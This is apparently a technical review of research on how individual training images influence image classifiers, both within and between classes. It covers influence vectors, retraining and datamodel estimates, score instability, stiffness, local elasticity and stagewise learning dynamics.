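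Tests on a version of ImageNet with altered textures give better evidence that the adversarially trained network relies more on shape, which people also favour. Before any fine-tuning, it classified 20.1% of these images correctly, compared with 11.4% for the normal network, even though it was much worse on ordinary ImageNet (57.9% against 76.1%). After fine-tuning on the altered images, the figures were 64.2% and 36.1%. These results don't depend on influence scores, and the match rates add little to them until someone has checked the gradient norms.

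### One score per class

A class-to-class matrix doesn't show differences between training images of the same class. In *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?*, Nahin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) instead give each training image an influence vector with one score per class. Each score is the image's total influence on that class's validation images, which are labelled images held out from training. With ten classes, a training image of a dog gets ten scores, which might show that it improves performance on dogs, worsens it on cats and hardly affects it on ships.

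With two classes, one can plot each image's vector of scores as a point. An image helps both classes if both scores are positive, harms both if both are negative, and helps one while harming the other if the signs differ. With ten classes, there are 1,024 possible combinations of signs, and in all but two of them the image helps some classes and harms others.

Even if every image helps some classes and hurts others, changing the weights of several images together can still help all the classes. For example, if one image has the scores (3, −1) and another has (−1, 2), giving both extra weight has a combined effect of (2, 1), which helps both classes. This is impossible if all the points lie on one line through the origin with a negative slope, because any combination stays on that line. Nahin and colleagues therefore say that a classifier has reached its ceiling when all the points lie close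 to the line y = −x.

This criterion can only be informative on validation images separate from the training images. If one computed the vectors on the training images at the best parameters, the same rule that makes the rows of the matrix add up to zero would make each vector's scores add up to zero. Every point would then lie on that line, however bad the classifier was.

Nahin and colleagues trained logistic regression models on two artificial datasets with two classes. In one, they flipped the labels of 70 of the 600 points. The mislabelled points mostly harmed both classes, while many correctly labelled points helped one class and harmed the other. After three rounds of removing the harmful points and retraining, no mislabelled points remained.

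In the other dataset, all the labels were correct but no straight boundary could separate the classes. The points fell roughly on a line, as expected at a ceiling. This ceiling is specific to logistic regression, which can draw only straight boundaries. A more flexible classifier could have done better on both classes.

Nahin and colleagues' check for CIFAR-10 doesn't work. They want to know whether the vectors, with ten classes, lie on a flat nine-dimensional surface. They infer that the vectors don't, because the direction in which they vary most accounts for over 20% of the variation. But this could be true whether or not the vectors lie on such a surface. They would have to check whether the variation is close to zero in the direction where it is smallest.

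### Do the off-diagonal scores predict anything?

Nahin and colleagues' removal test is more convincing. For each class, they removed the top 10% of helpful training images, retrained a small ResNet-9, and measured the change in accuracy for every class. They did the same with the top 10% of harmful images. They used CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes.

Removing images that helped a class lowered its accuracy, and removing harmful ones raised it. The effects on other classes were mixed. Across all pairs of classes, the rank correlation between predicted influence and the actual change in accuracy was above 0.8.

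The diagonal alone can't explain such a high correlation. On CIFAR-10, only 10 of the 100 cells are on the diagonal. If those ten were the most extreme in both rankings and the other 90 were in random order, the correlation would be only about 0.27. So the off-diagonal scores must also be informative, at least when added up over many images. This limits Nguyen and colleagues' claim that influence between classes is mostly noise. Influence between classes may be noise for a single pair of examples and still predict the effect of removing thousands of images.

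Nahin and colleagues select the helpful images by score and don't break them down by label, so the test doesn't show how often these images have the label of the class they help. They do chart how many CIFAR-10 training images help and harm each class. But because the images are counted separately for each class, the chart can't show how many of them help every class or harm every class.

### Improving some classes without harming others

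To choose the weights of the training images, Nahin and colleagues use linear programming, a standard way to maximise a weighted sum under constraints. Let wᵢ be the weight of training image i and Pₖ(i) its score for class k. The program maximises the sum of wᵢPₖ(i) over all training images and all target classes, the ones that need improvement. For every class k, it also requires

Σ wᵢPₖ(i) ≥ αₖ Σ Pₖ(i)

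The number αₖ sets how much of the total predicted benefit must stay with class k. A genetic algorithm searches for good values. It tries many sets of values, trains for one epoch (one pass through the training images) with the weights each set produces, and then combines and varies the most successful sets. It rejects any set that fails to improve the target classes, and it penalises sets that make the other classes worse.

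The main gains reported for CIFAR-10 compare epoch 11 with epoch 10, rather than with an epoch 11 of ordinary training. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 81.1% on airplanes and from 66.7% to 74.3% on birds. (The paper numbers the classes; the names here follow the usual CIFAR-10 order.) But accuracy on a class can change a lot in one epoch even in ordinary training. Between epochs 15 and 16 of ordinary training, it rose by nine points on birds and almost ten on cats, and fell by 3.6 on dogs.

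The paper contains both figures for the last epoch, in separate comparisons that start from epoch 18. The targets were birds, cats, deer and dogs.

| Class | Epoch 18 | Ordinary epoch 19 | Reweighted epoch 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 70.3 | 72.5 | 70.4 |
| Cat | 72.4 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| Deer | 78.1 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| Dog | 75.8 | 81.0 | 79.5 |

Ordinary training raised accuracy on dogs more than reweighting did, though Nahin and colleagues present the rise for dogs as their largest gain. Reweighting gave higher accuracy than ordinary training on cats and deer but lower accuracy on birds and dogs. On average across the four targets, it gained only half a point over ordinary training.

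Where Nahin and colleagues compare reweighting with an ordinary epoch, the gains are small. At epoch 16 they targeted dogs, horses and trucks, whose accuracy had just dropped, and reweighting raised it by 1.3, 1.1 and 2.4 points. Accuracy on cats fell by only 0.1 points and accuracy on automobiles rose by 0.2, so helping dogs and trucks didn't noticeably harm the classes most easily confused with them. This may be because only some dog images harm cats and the program gives those images less weight. But the genetic algorithm picks the best of many trial epochs, and if it judged them on the same images used for the final figures, some of the gain is luck.

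On a harder dataset, reweighting again improved some classes but lowered accuracy on another. Nahin and colleagues used 55,000 ImageNet images in 11 broad classes and targeted four of them. Reweighting improved all four by 1.4 to 7.7 points compared with an ordinary epoch 19, but accuracy on one of the other classes was 13.3 points lower (48.1% instead of 61.4%).

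## What retraining shows about same-label and different-label influence

Retraining a network without one of its training images measures that image's influence directly. This requires no Hessian and no choice of layer, so it avoids the kind of calculation error that may explain the influence function's low match rates on CIFAR-10.

Two networks trained on the same images disagree on some test images because they started from different random parameters, so researchers have to train many networks with a given training image and many without it to find out how much it matters. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang calculate that testing 50,000 training images one at a time would take millions of training runs, even at modest precision.

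### Random subsets instead of single deletions

Feldman and Zhang reduce the cost by leaving out many images at once, so that every network provides evidence about every training image:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a network on it.
2. Record which test images the network classifies correctly.
3. Repeat with new random subsets, for a total of 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100.
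4. For each pair of a training image z and a test image t, compare the networks that had z in their subset with those that did not.

influence of z on t = share of networks correct on t with z − share correct on t without z

With 2,000 networks, each training image is in about 1,400 subsets and missing from about 600. If 80% of the networks trained with the image (1,120 of 1,400) classify the test image correctly, but only 60% of those trained without it (360 of 600) do, its influence on that test image is 0.20. Larger subsets would be closer to the full training set, but fewer networks would be trained without each image.

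Retraining still takes a lot of computing time. Each ImageNet network took about 50 hours to train on eight GPUs, so training all 2,000 on one eight-GPU machine would take more than 11 years. Training the CIFAR-100 networks on a single GPU would take almost two years.

The result also differs from the leave-one-out effect when training images can replace each other. Suppose a network classifies a test image correctly whenever its training subset contains at least one of two near-identical photographs. Deleting either one from the full training set doesn't change the prediction. With 70% subsets, networks trained on the first photograph are always right, and networks trained without it are right 70% of the time, because 70% of them have the second. Each photograph therefore has an influence of 0.30. With ten interchangeable photographs, the influence of each falls to 0.3⁹, or about 0.00002.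 A typical cat photograph among hundreds of similar ones will have an influence close to zero, even if together they matter a lot.

### Strong pairs with the same label

Feldman and Zhang tested a theory of why networks memorise training labels. It assumes that each class contains many kinds of image, some so rare that the training set has only one example. A network can classify test images of a rare kind correctly only if it memorises the label of that one example. Training can't separate these useful examples from outliers and mislabelled images, so the network memorises those too.

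If this is right, some memorised training images should each have a large effect on a particular test image. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test images with the same true label, in which the training image had a self-influence of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images in these pairs | Test images with only one such training image |
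|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33% of the test set) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

On ImageNet, 89% of the test images in these pairs had only one training image above the thresholds. The two images in a pair usually looked very similar. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs in the same series. But more than 80% of the influences were lower, and in most of those pairs the two images came from different series.

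For CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang checked the pairs by removing all their training images and training 100 new networks. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4% on the 888 test images and by 2.54 points on the whole test set. The 888 images accounted for 2.38 of those points, so the removed images had almost no net effect on the rest of the test set, most of which belongs to other classes. Some removed images may still have helped or harmed individual test images of other classes, if those effects cancelled out.

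Most memorised images had no strong effect on any test image with the same label. Of the 18,099 training images that the full CIFAR-100 networks memorised, fewer than 6% can appear in the 1,015 pairs. But memorised images are useful as a group. Removing the ImageNet training images with a self-influence of at least 0.3, about 32% of the total, lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

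*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates self-influence from cross-influence, a term from Kulynych and colleagues (2025). Cross-influence is how much adding one example to the rest of the training set changes the probability that the trained network classifies another example correctly. The two examples can have different labels. The paper's example of a memorised image is a cat labelled as a chair. Its self-influence is high because a network would not call it a chair without having trained on it, but it is unlikely to help the network classify photographs of real chairs.

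### What the search left out

Feldman and Zhang counted only pairs with the same label, so their 1,641 ImageNet pairs can't be used to estimate how common strong different-label influence is. They also counted only positive influence, so the search excluded harmful images, whether or not the labels matched. They say they used only same-label pairs because their theory explains only how a training image helps others with the same label, and because the restriction reduces noise.

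The argument about noise depends on how precise the estimates are. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images, which makes 64 billion pairs. Only about 64 million of them share a label. Feldman and Zhang prove a bound on the average squared error of an estimate from t networks. With 70% subsets, it is

1/(0.3t) + 1/(0.7t), plus a negligible term

For 2,000 networks, this gives a standard deviation of at most 0.049, so the threshold of 0.15 is about three standard deviations above zero. If the errors were normally distributed and had that standard deviation, about 70 million of the 64 billion pairs would pass the threshold by chance, too many to pick out the pairs with real influence.

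However, the bound is much looser than the actual error. It would also predict about 68,000 false finds among same-label pairs alone, far more than the total number found. The proof uses separate networks for the two halves of the comparison, whereas Feldman and Zhang used every network for both, and it allows for more variation than a right-or-wrong result can have. Without these two sources of slack, the standard deviation is at most 0.024, and the threshold is six standard deviations above zero. Chance would then produce about 25 false finds among all 64 billion pairs.

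At a threshold of 0.15, noise is therefore a weak reason to exclude pairs with different labels, although at 0.10 there could be more than a million false positives. The same 2,000 networks would be enough to count the strong different-label pairs, both helpful and harmful.

Pairs close to the threshold are less certain. When Feldman and Zhang repeated the CIFAR-100 search with two separate sets of 2,000 networks, they found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs found with each set were also found with the other.

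### Datamodels: one weight per training image

Counting correct answers also fails when every network classifies a test image correctly, because every training image then gets an influence of zero, whatever its label. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) found in *Datamodels* that more than 30% of CIFAR-10 test images were either always classified correctly or always classified incorrectly. They therefore measure the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin can change even if the prediction does not.

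The datamodel for each test image predicts this margin:

predicted margin = constant + sum of the weights of the training images in the subset

The fit penalises the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small ResNet-9 networks on random halves of the training set. Each took 17 seconds, so a machine with eight GPUs could train them all in about a week. They also trained 150,000 networks on satellite images from Functional Map of the World, a dataset with 62 types of land use.

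Ilyas and colleagues prove that a datamodel's weights become proportional to Feldman and Zhang's influences as the number of networks grows, if one fits the datamodel to whether each network answers correctly instead of to its margin, drops the penalty, and trains each network on a random half of the training set.

A simple sum described the training of a deep network very well, although this was not guaranteed. On new random halves of CIFAR-10, the predicted margins had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the actual margins, averaged over 100 networks per subset. The formula also worked for sets of images chosen for their expected effect, which are very different from random halves. When Ilyas and colleagues removed such sets from the full training set, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in the margin was 0.96.

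The training images with the largest positive weights tended to be similar images of the same class as the test image, and those with the largest negative weights tended to be similar images of other classes. These extremes are mostly what this report earlier called support and oppose. The evidence is a display of randomly chosen test images with their top and bottom training images, which is fairer than showing hand-picked examples but doesn't give the rate at which labels match. Ilyas and colleagues have released the weights, so anyone could calculate that rate without training any networks.

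Using the margin does not by itself guarantee the match. In the earlier example of a dog that helps a cat, a training step on the dog raises the margin between cat and deer by 0.30, twice as much as a step on the well-fitted cat.

The match rate may also depend on the size of the subsets. If ten photographs are interchangeable, each has an influence of 0.002 when the subsets contain half the training set, but 0.39 when they contain a tenth. Ilyas and colleagues found that small subsets brought out the effects of larger groups of images, and that the top-ranked images sometimes changed. Networks trained on a tenth of the images were much less accurate (71.6% compared with 89.6%), so part of the change may come from using less accurate networks.

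### Copies of test images in the training set

Some top-ranked training images have the same label as the test image because they show the same object. For each CIFAR-10 test image, Ilyas and colleagues showed nine crowd workers the image next to the training images with the largest positive and negative weights. For roughly 10% of the test images, more than half of the workers marked a training image as a near-duplicate or a picture of the same scene.

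The vast majority of these copies had positive weights, as expected if they carried the same label as the test image. Copies can therefore raise the label-match rate without providing evidence of how a network generalises from one cat to another. Excluding the affected test images would make the match rate more informative.

### Removing images and changing their labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested how much a prediction depends on the most helpful training images. For each of 300 random CIFAR-10 test images, they removed the training images with the largest positive weights and retrained. For half the test images, removing about 200 to 250 of the 50,000 training images was enough to make the networks misclassify the image on average. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 was enough.

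Removing arbitrary images of the same class was much less effective than removing the images selected by datamodels. Ilyas and colleagues also tested selection by influence functions, TracIn, feature similarity, and random choice within the class. Even with the best of these four methods, changing a fifth of the predictions required removing more than 600 training images per test image. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, and most of them are replaceable for any one test image.

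In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept the helpful images but changed their labels to the wrong class that the networks scored highest for the test image. Relabeling 35 images was enough to change half the predictions. Because the images themselves were unchanged, this is direct evidence of how much the label matters. Relabeling a helpful image takes away its support for the correct class, as removing it would, and also adds support for the wrong class.

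### Removing a whole class

Retraining without a few typical images reveals little about their influence, because similar images remain in the training set. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a training set of circles and stars. A network retrained without two of its many circles still recognises circles, but removing one of a few stars can make the network misclassify that star. They distinguish between undoing the effect of particular examples and removing everything a network learned from examples of that kind.

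Removing a whole class from an ordinary classifier's training set reveals little about how that class's images affect the classification of others. If no training image is labeled cat, the network never learns to give that answer, so it will misclassify practically every cat however good its features are. Removing all the dogs should improve accuracy on cats simply because the network no longer learns to give the most likely wrong answer.

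The transfer learning experiment by Jain and colleagues avoids this problem, since the ImageNet classes they removed from pre-training could affect the CIFAR-10 predictions only through the features. The results for ordinary classifiers could be quite different, because their training labels also affect predictions directly through the last layer.

### Different random seeds, different scores

K and Søgaard (2021) argue in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* that leave-one-out scores for deep networks are too unstable to serve as a standard for other methods. They trained small convolutional networks to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images from MNIST, and the letter A from B, using about 800 from CoMNIST, a similar dataset. They deleted one training image at a time, retrained from the same random starting parameters, and recorded the change in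 loss on 200 test images. Then they repeated the process from other starting parameters and compared the scores.

| Score | Correlation between starting points, MNIST | Correlation, CoMNIST | Overlap of the top 10%, MNIST | Overlap, CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.04 | 0.01 | 19% | 12% |
| Influence function | 0.02 | 0.00 | 26% | 27% |
| Representer points | 0.86 | 0.63 | 62% | 64% |
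| Gradient cosine | 0.96 | 0.96 | 55% | 35% |

The leave-one-out scores differed almost completely from one starting point to the next. They varied similarly when only the order of the training images or the number of images per training step changed. In hindsight, this is unsurprising for such an easy task. The networks were 95% to 100% accurate, and removing one digit in a thousand has a much smaller effect than random variation.

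The high correlations for the gradient cosine are inflated by the labels. With two classes, the label largely fixes the sign of this score, so it will rate same-label images as helpful and different-label images as harmful in both networks. A score of +1 for every matching label and −1 for every other would correlate perfectly between networks but contain no information about them. The much lower overlap of the top 10% fits this explanation, because it depends mostly on the order of images that share the test image's label. K and Søgaard also report that representer points and the two gradient scores did worst at finding training images that an attacker had tampered with, even though these scores were among the most stable.

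Their remedy is to average each score over many networks, which they say makes all the methods much more stable. If leave-one-out scores from different starting points are independent noisy measurements of the same value, a correlation of 0.04 between them means about 96% of the variation is noise. Raising the correlation between two averages to 0.9 would then take about 200 retrainings for every deleted image, or 200,000 networks for just 1,000 training images.

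Training on random subsets makes this averaging practical, because each network contributes to the average for every training image. This let Feldman and Zhang repeat their search on CIFAR-100 and find largely the same pairs. They found similar pairs with other types of network, especially when the networks were about equally accurate. Ilyas and colleagues also averaged over 20 networks each time they tested the effect of removing images.

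Averaging doesn't answer K and Søgaard's objection for a particular network, though, because the averages describe only the typical one.

### Scores that answer different questions

Two influence scores can disagree even without noise because they measure different effects. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes every score by three choices: the result measured on the test image, the change made to the training data, and how the model then responds. The retraining experiments differ in the first two.

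| Experiment | Change to the training data | Result on the test image |
|---|---|---|
| K and Søgaard | One image missing from the full set | Loss |
| Feldman and Zhang | One image missing from a random 70% | Share of correct answers |
| Ilyas and colleagues | One image missing from a random half | Margin |
| Jain and colleagues | One class missing from pre-training | Probability of the correct class |

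Li and colleagues tested how much each choice matters using logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST, where they could compute the effects accurately. They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of images the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

Training images can be ranked by the effect that a single training step on each one has on the loss, the margin or the correct class's score. Rankings by loss and by margin had a τ of 0.75, while rankings by loss and by the correct class's score had a τ of only 0.41. Changing how the model is assumed to respond made an even larger difference. The effect of one training step on the loss was almost unrelated to the effect estimated with the inverse Hessian, which lets the model settle into a new optimum (τ = 0.04).

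Li and colleagues did not set out to measure the effect of labels, but it can be estimated from their results. Pixel values are normally non-negative, so the same rule applies as for a last layer with ReLU features. Only same-label images can raise the correct class's score, and small steps on them also lower the loss. The two measures agreed on whether an image helped or harmed in only 57% of cases. By this rule, the other 43% must all involve different-label images that lowered both the score and the loss. If about 90% of the pairs had different labels, as expected with ten classes, nearly half of the different-label images lowered the loss.

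Although far more of the helpful images had other labels than the test image's, most of those can't have helped much. Li and colleagues also ranked images by their effect on the correct class's score. Only images with the test image's label could raise that score, and about 10% of the images had that label, so the top 5% must all have had it. The top 5% by loss overlapped with this group by 79%, so at least 79% of the most helpful images by loss had the test image's label.

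This applies to a single training step in a simple model. It may not hold for removing an image and retraining, since the inverse Hessian gave such a different ranking. Li and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The rankings by loss and by class score again agreed only moderately (τ = 0.50). The comparison between removing an image and giving it more weight is hard to interpret, because the two methods agreed on whether an image was helpful or harmful in only 5% to 11% of cases, far less than the 50% expected by chance. One possible reason is that the network had not fully converged, so further training changed the test loss in the same direction whichever image they removed or reweighted.

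Measuring influence on the correct class's score rather than on the loss also changes which images a search for wrong labels finds. Li and colleagues changed 20% of the labels in a CIFAR-10 training set, trained a ResNet-18 on it, and used TracIn to rank the training images by how much they harmed the model's performance on a set of correctly labelled images. Of the 10% ranked most harmful, 83% had wrong labels when they measured harm by the class score, but only 54% when they used the loss. Removing these images and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 and 1.1 points, respectively. With a method based on the inverse Hessian, however, ranking by the loss found more of the wrong labels than ranking by the class score.

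## How influence within and between classes changes during training

Retraining compares finished networks, so it can't show when during training an image had its effect. To find out, researchers pause training, take one small step on a single image, and measure how the loss or prediction for another image changes.

### Stiffness

*Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) calls a pair of images stiff if a small training step on one also lowers the loss on the other, which happens when the dot product of their gradients is positive. Sign stiffness is the average sign of that product over many pairs. A value of 0.6 means that 80% of the steps lower the other image's loss and 20% raise it. Cosine stiffness is the average cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Neither measure depends on gradient length, so neither falls just because the network's errors get smaller.

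Fort and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At several points during training, they froze the weights and compared the images' gradients over all layers, typically for about 500 images (3,000 for CIFAR-100). They averaged the results by class, as in the class-to-class matrices of finished models. Results were similar for training and validation images.

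On Fashion-MNIST, a gradient step on one image helped other images of its class even before training, but had no consistent effect on images of other classes. Fort and colleagues suggest that the network was picking up crude shared features, such as brightness. The labels alone could also produce this pattern, because an untrained network's residuals are nearly identical for images with the same label and almost perpendicular for images with different labels.

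As training went on, stiffness within classes stayed high and stiffness between classes rose. Once the network began to overfit, both fell towards zero. A training step on one image of a shirt then no longer reliably lowered the loss on another, even if both images were in the training set.

The rise in stiffness between classes may only mean that images of different classes came to harm each other less. When Fort and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on sentence pairs, stiffness between classes started out negative and rose toward zero, so examples of other classes did less harm but didn't become helpful. They describe the BERT results as very similar to those for images.

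The later fall within classes is harder to explain from the last layer. With ReLU features and cross-entropy loss, that layer's contribution can't be negative for two images with the same label. If about half the same-label steps do harm, the lower layers must be outweighing it. (Gradients so small that the computer rounds them to zero would also bring the average down.)

Among images of one class, stiffness fell as the distance between their pixel values grew. Fort and colleagues fitted a straight line to this decline and recorded the distance at which the line reached zero. That distance shrank during training, so learning from an image helped only increasingly similar images of the same class. Higher learning rates also shortened the distance, even among networks with the same training loss.

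### Related classes on CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 groups its hundred classes into 20 superclasses of five, one of which contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow trees. Fort and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on only the hundred class labels, to a test accuracy of about 60%. Stiffness between two classes of the same superclass was clearly higher than the average between different classes, but lower than within a single class. Stiffness also showed a broader division between living and non-living things. Stiffness between related classes stayed above the average throughout training, though all the values declined.

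We would expect the opposite in the last layer. If the network confuses trees mainly with other trees, images of an oak and a maple should harm each other there, as dogs and cats did in the experiment by Diao and colleagues, while images of an oak and a truck should barely affect each other.

The extra stiffness probably comes from the lower layers. A training step on an oak image can improve features that also suit maples, and this may outweigh the competition between their class scores. The network may instead mistake both trees for the same third class. Fort and colleagues don't separate the layers, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Their averages could also hide individual pairs that behave like the cat and dog classes.

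### Local elasticity

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, look at predictions instead of losses. They take a step on an image x and compare how far the predictions for x and another image x′ move:

relative change = |change in the prediction for x′| / |change in the prediction for x|

A network is locally elastic if this ratio is large for similar images and small for dissimilar ones. A training step on an image of an Egyptian cat should change the prediction for a Persian cat a lot, but a step on a German shepherd should barely change the prediction for a trailer truck. The ratio has no sign, so a large value may mean that the step made the prediction better or worse.

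In a linear classifier, the ratio is the absolute value of (x·x′ + 1)/(‖x‖² + 1), which training can't change. If x′ is ten times as bright as x, its prediction can change nearly ten times as much as the prediction for x. For a two-layer network with ReLU units and random weights, He and Su derive an extra factor, which is the share of the hidden units responding to x that also respond to x′. Dissimilar images activate fewer units in common, so they affect each other less.

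He and Su checked this on two artificial datasets. The relative change correlated with the distance between two points at −0.97 and −0.92 for ReLU networks, but at −0.48 and −0.14 for linear ones.

For images, they tested whether influence could distinguish two classes that the network was not trained to separate. For example, they gave 5s and 8s the same label and trained a network to tell them from 3s and 9s. After each training step on a 5 or an 8, they recorded the change in the predictions for all the 5s and 8s, divided by the size of the error that produced the step. They then used these measurements to sort the digits into two groups. Because the 5s and 8s shared a label, any success in separating them had to come from the network's gradients.

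The table gives the percentage of digits sorted correctly, where 50% is chance. "Trained first" means He and Su trained the network before they began recording.

| Digits | Pixels alone | Linear network | ReLU network, random start | ReLU network, trained first | Convolutional network, trained first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 8 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 50.4 | 71.0 | 64.1 |
| 4 and 9 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 63.8 | 69.5 |
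| 7 and 9 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 55.7 | 64.6 | 91.3 |
| 5 and 9 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 56.6 | 67.8 | 97.6 |
| 3 and 5 | 69.0 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 71.5 | 75.3 |
| 3 and 8 | 76.5 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 78.8 | 87.4 |

The linear network and the ReLU network at random initialization did at most about one percentage point better than sorting by pixels. Influence within a digit class exceeded influence between classes by more than the pixels could explain, but only after training.

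These results depend heavily on the setup. When He and Su replaced the 3s and 9s with other digits, the ReLU network's accuracy on 5s and 8s fell from 71% to between 50% and 55%. The results in the table also come from training with squared error. Image classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which lowered the ReLU network's accuracy to between 52% and 65% across the six pairs. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the method used in the table scored between 50% and 54%, and the best result for any version was 63%, for cars and birds.

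He and Su also took training steps on images of tabby cats with a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet. Predictions for tiger cats changed significantly more than those for warplanes (p = 0.0007), but the average relative change they report is larger for warplanes (6.6) than for tiger cats (4.4). Relative change is divided by the change in the prediction for the tabby cat itself, so it becomes very large when that prediction barely changes. A few such cats may have dominated the averages.

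Su (2021), in *Neurashed*, describes the same effect in a VGG-19 network, using class scores for brown bears, leopards and tigers. He attributes it to each image activating a chain of features, all of which are strengthened by a training step on that image. Leopards and tigers share more of these features with each other than with bears. Since his measure also has no sign, it doesn't show whether training on a leopard image helps the network recognise a tiger or makes it mistake the tiger for a leopard.

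### A measure for several classes

The original ratio assumes that the network outputs a single number. In *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) adapt it to classifiers by comparing the whole set of class probabilities before and after the step. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different. As before, they divide the change for x′ by the change for x. They then average this ratio over every pairing of 20 images from one class with 20 from another.

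Dan and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 to find the three classes it classified most accurately, then trained another on only those three. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, these were the digits 0, 2 and 4, and for CIFAR-10 they were planes, cars and ships. In both datasets, the ratio within a class stayed roughly constant during training, while the ratio between classes kept falling. The original measure, averaged in the same way, didn't separate the within-class and between-class cases. They say that the new measure also separates them better on CIFAR-100.

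Part of the sharper contrast comes from using KL divergence, which for small changes grows roughly with the square of the change in the probabilities. If a training step on one image moves the prediction for another image of the same class half as far as the prediction for the trained image, and the prediction for an image of a different class a tenth as far, the KL ratios are about 0.25 and 0.01. Squaring therefore turns a fivefold gap into a twenty-five-fold gap with no change in the network. But it can't explain why the ratio between classes fell during training.

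The choice of classes limits the result more, and cats and dogs would have been a harder test. The network probably confuses the three easiest classes least, so influence between them should fade early.

Stiffness within classes eventually fell to zero, while Dan and colleagues' ratio within classes held steady. Both findings can be true because only stiffness has a sign, which separates helpful changes from harmful ones. Two images of a class may keep changing each other's predictions by the same amount while more of those changes become harmful. The networks also differed, and Dan and colleagues' networks may have overfitted less.

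### When the features of a class come together

If training continues long after the network has fitted its training images, the last-layer features often reach a state called neural collapse. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) defines this state by two changes: the features of all training images in a class converge on the class average, and the class averages spread out at equal angles to each other. The paper credits Papyan and colleagues with describing neural collapse in 2020.

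At the last layer, this would make the members of a class interchangeable. Two training cats with identical features also get identical class scores and residuals, so they have the same influence on any test image, even one with different features. A ranking could still put cats first for a test cat, but their order would be arbitrary. A truck labelled cat would also tie with them if the network had memorised its label. Representer points already behaved much like this in tests by Sui and colleagues.

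Real networks collapse only partly, and the small differences that remain still determine the order of influence. Earlier layers can also separate images that the last layer no longer distinguishes, as Hanawa and colleagues' subclass test suggested for MobileNetV2.

*Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* (Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues, 2023) connects collapse to influence between images. The tangent kernel is a table of dot products between the gradients of the network's outputs, so it describes how strongly a training step on one image moves the outputs for another. Seleznova and colleagues assume that these values are larger within classes than between them, and prove that collapse can follow from this pattern in networks trained with squared error. The proof doesn't explain why the pattern arises. Their experiments on three types of network and three datasets support the theory.

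### Broad categories before fine ones

Networks tend to learn broad categories before fine ones. *Hypernym Bias* reports that some signs of collapse appear earlier for broad categories than for the classes inside them. In *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026), the share of the gradient that concerned differences between classes in the same CIFAR-100 superclass rose from 68% to 74% over 200 epochs. The rest concerned differences between superclasses, which the network had largely learned earlier.

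The order in which a network learns to separate classes can change the sign of influence. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) use a small network that learns which properties belong to which living things. It first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Training on a dog helped the network learn about a sparrow while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered that learning once it began to separate mammals from birds.

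The residuals show how this can happen. Suppose a network has three outputs, for "animal", "fur" and "feathers", with targets of (1, 1, 0) for a dog and (1, 0, 1) for a sparrow. At first all outputs are zero, so the errors are (−1, −1, 0) and (−1, 0, −1). Their dot product is +1, and training on the dog also improves the outputs for the sparrow. Later the network correctly outputs 1 for "animal" for both, but still outputs 0.5 for "fur" and "feathers". The errors are now (0, −0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, −0.5), with a dot product of −0.5. As long as the network represents the two in the same way, training on the dog also wrongly raises the "fur" output for the sparrow.

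Lee and colleagues measured influence at each point in training with the method of Kreer and colleagues, which uses the covariance of two examples' losses. They predict sign changes from a formula for the moment when a network moves from one way of solving the task, A, to another, B:

covariance of two losses = average covariance within A and within B + P(A)·P(B)·Δ₁·Δ₂

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of solutions A and B, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are how much each example's average loss differs between the two solutions. A positive covariance means the examples help each other. The product P(A)·P(B) is largest, at 0.25, when both solutions are equally likely.

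Suppose the covariance within each solution is 0.05, and moving to B lowers the first loss by 1 but raises the second by 0.8. The total covariance is about +0.01 when the solutions have probabilities of 95% and 5%. It is −0.15 when each has a probability of 50%, so examples that had helped each other now harm each other. If both losses fell, the second term would be positive, and the examples would help each other most at 50% each.

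In the small network, the dog's harmful influence on the other examples peaked when the network began to represent them differently. Lee and colleagues also retrained the network without the dog and saw a similar pattern in the losses over time. In another experiment, they left out examples for only short periods, and the loss changed most when those periods coincided with the peak in influence. This is good evidence that the peaks reflect real effects.

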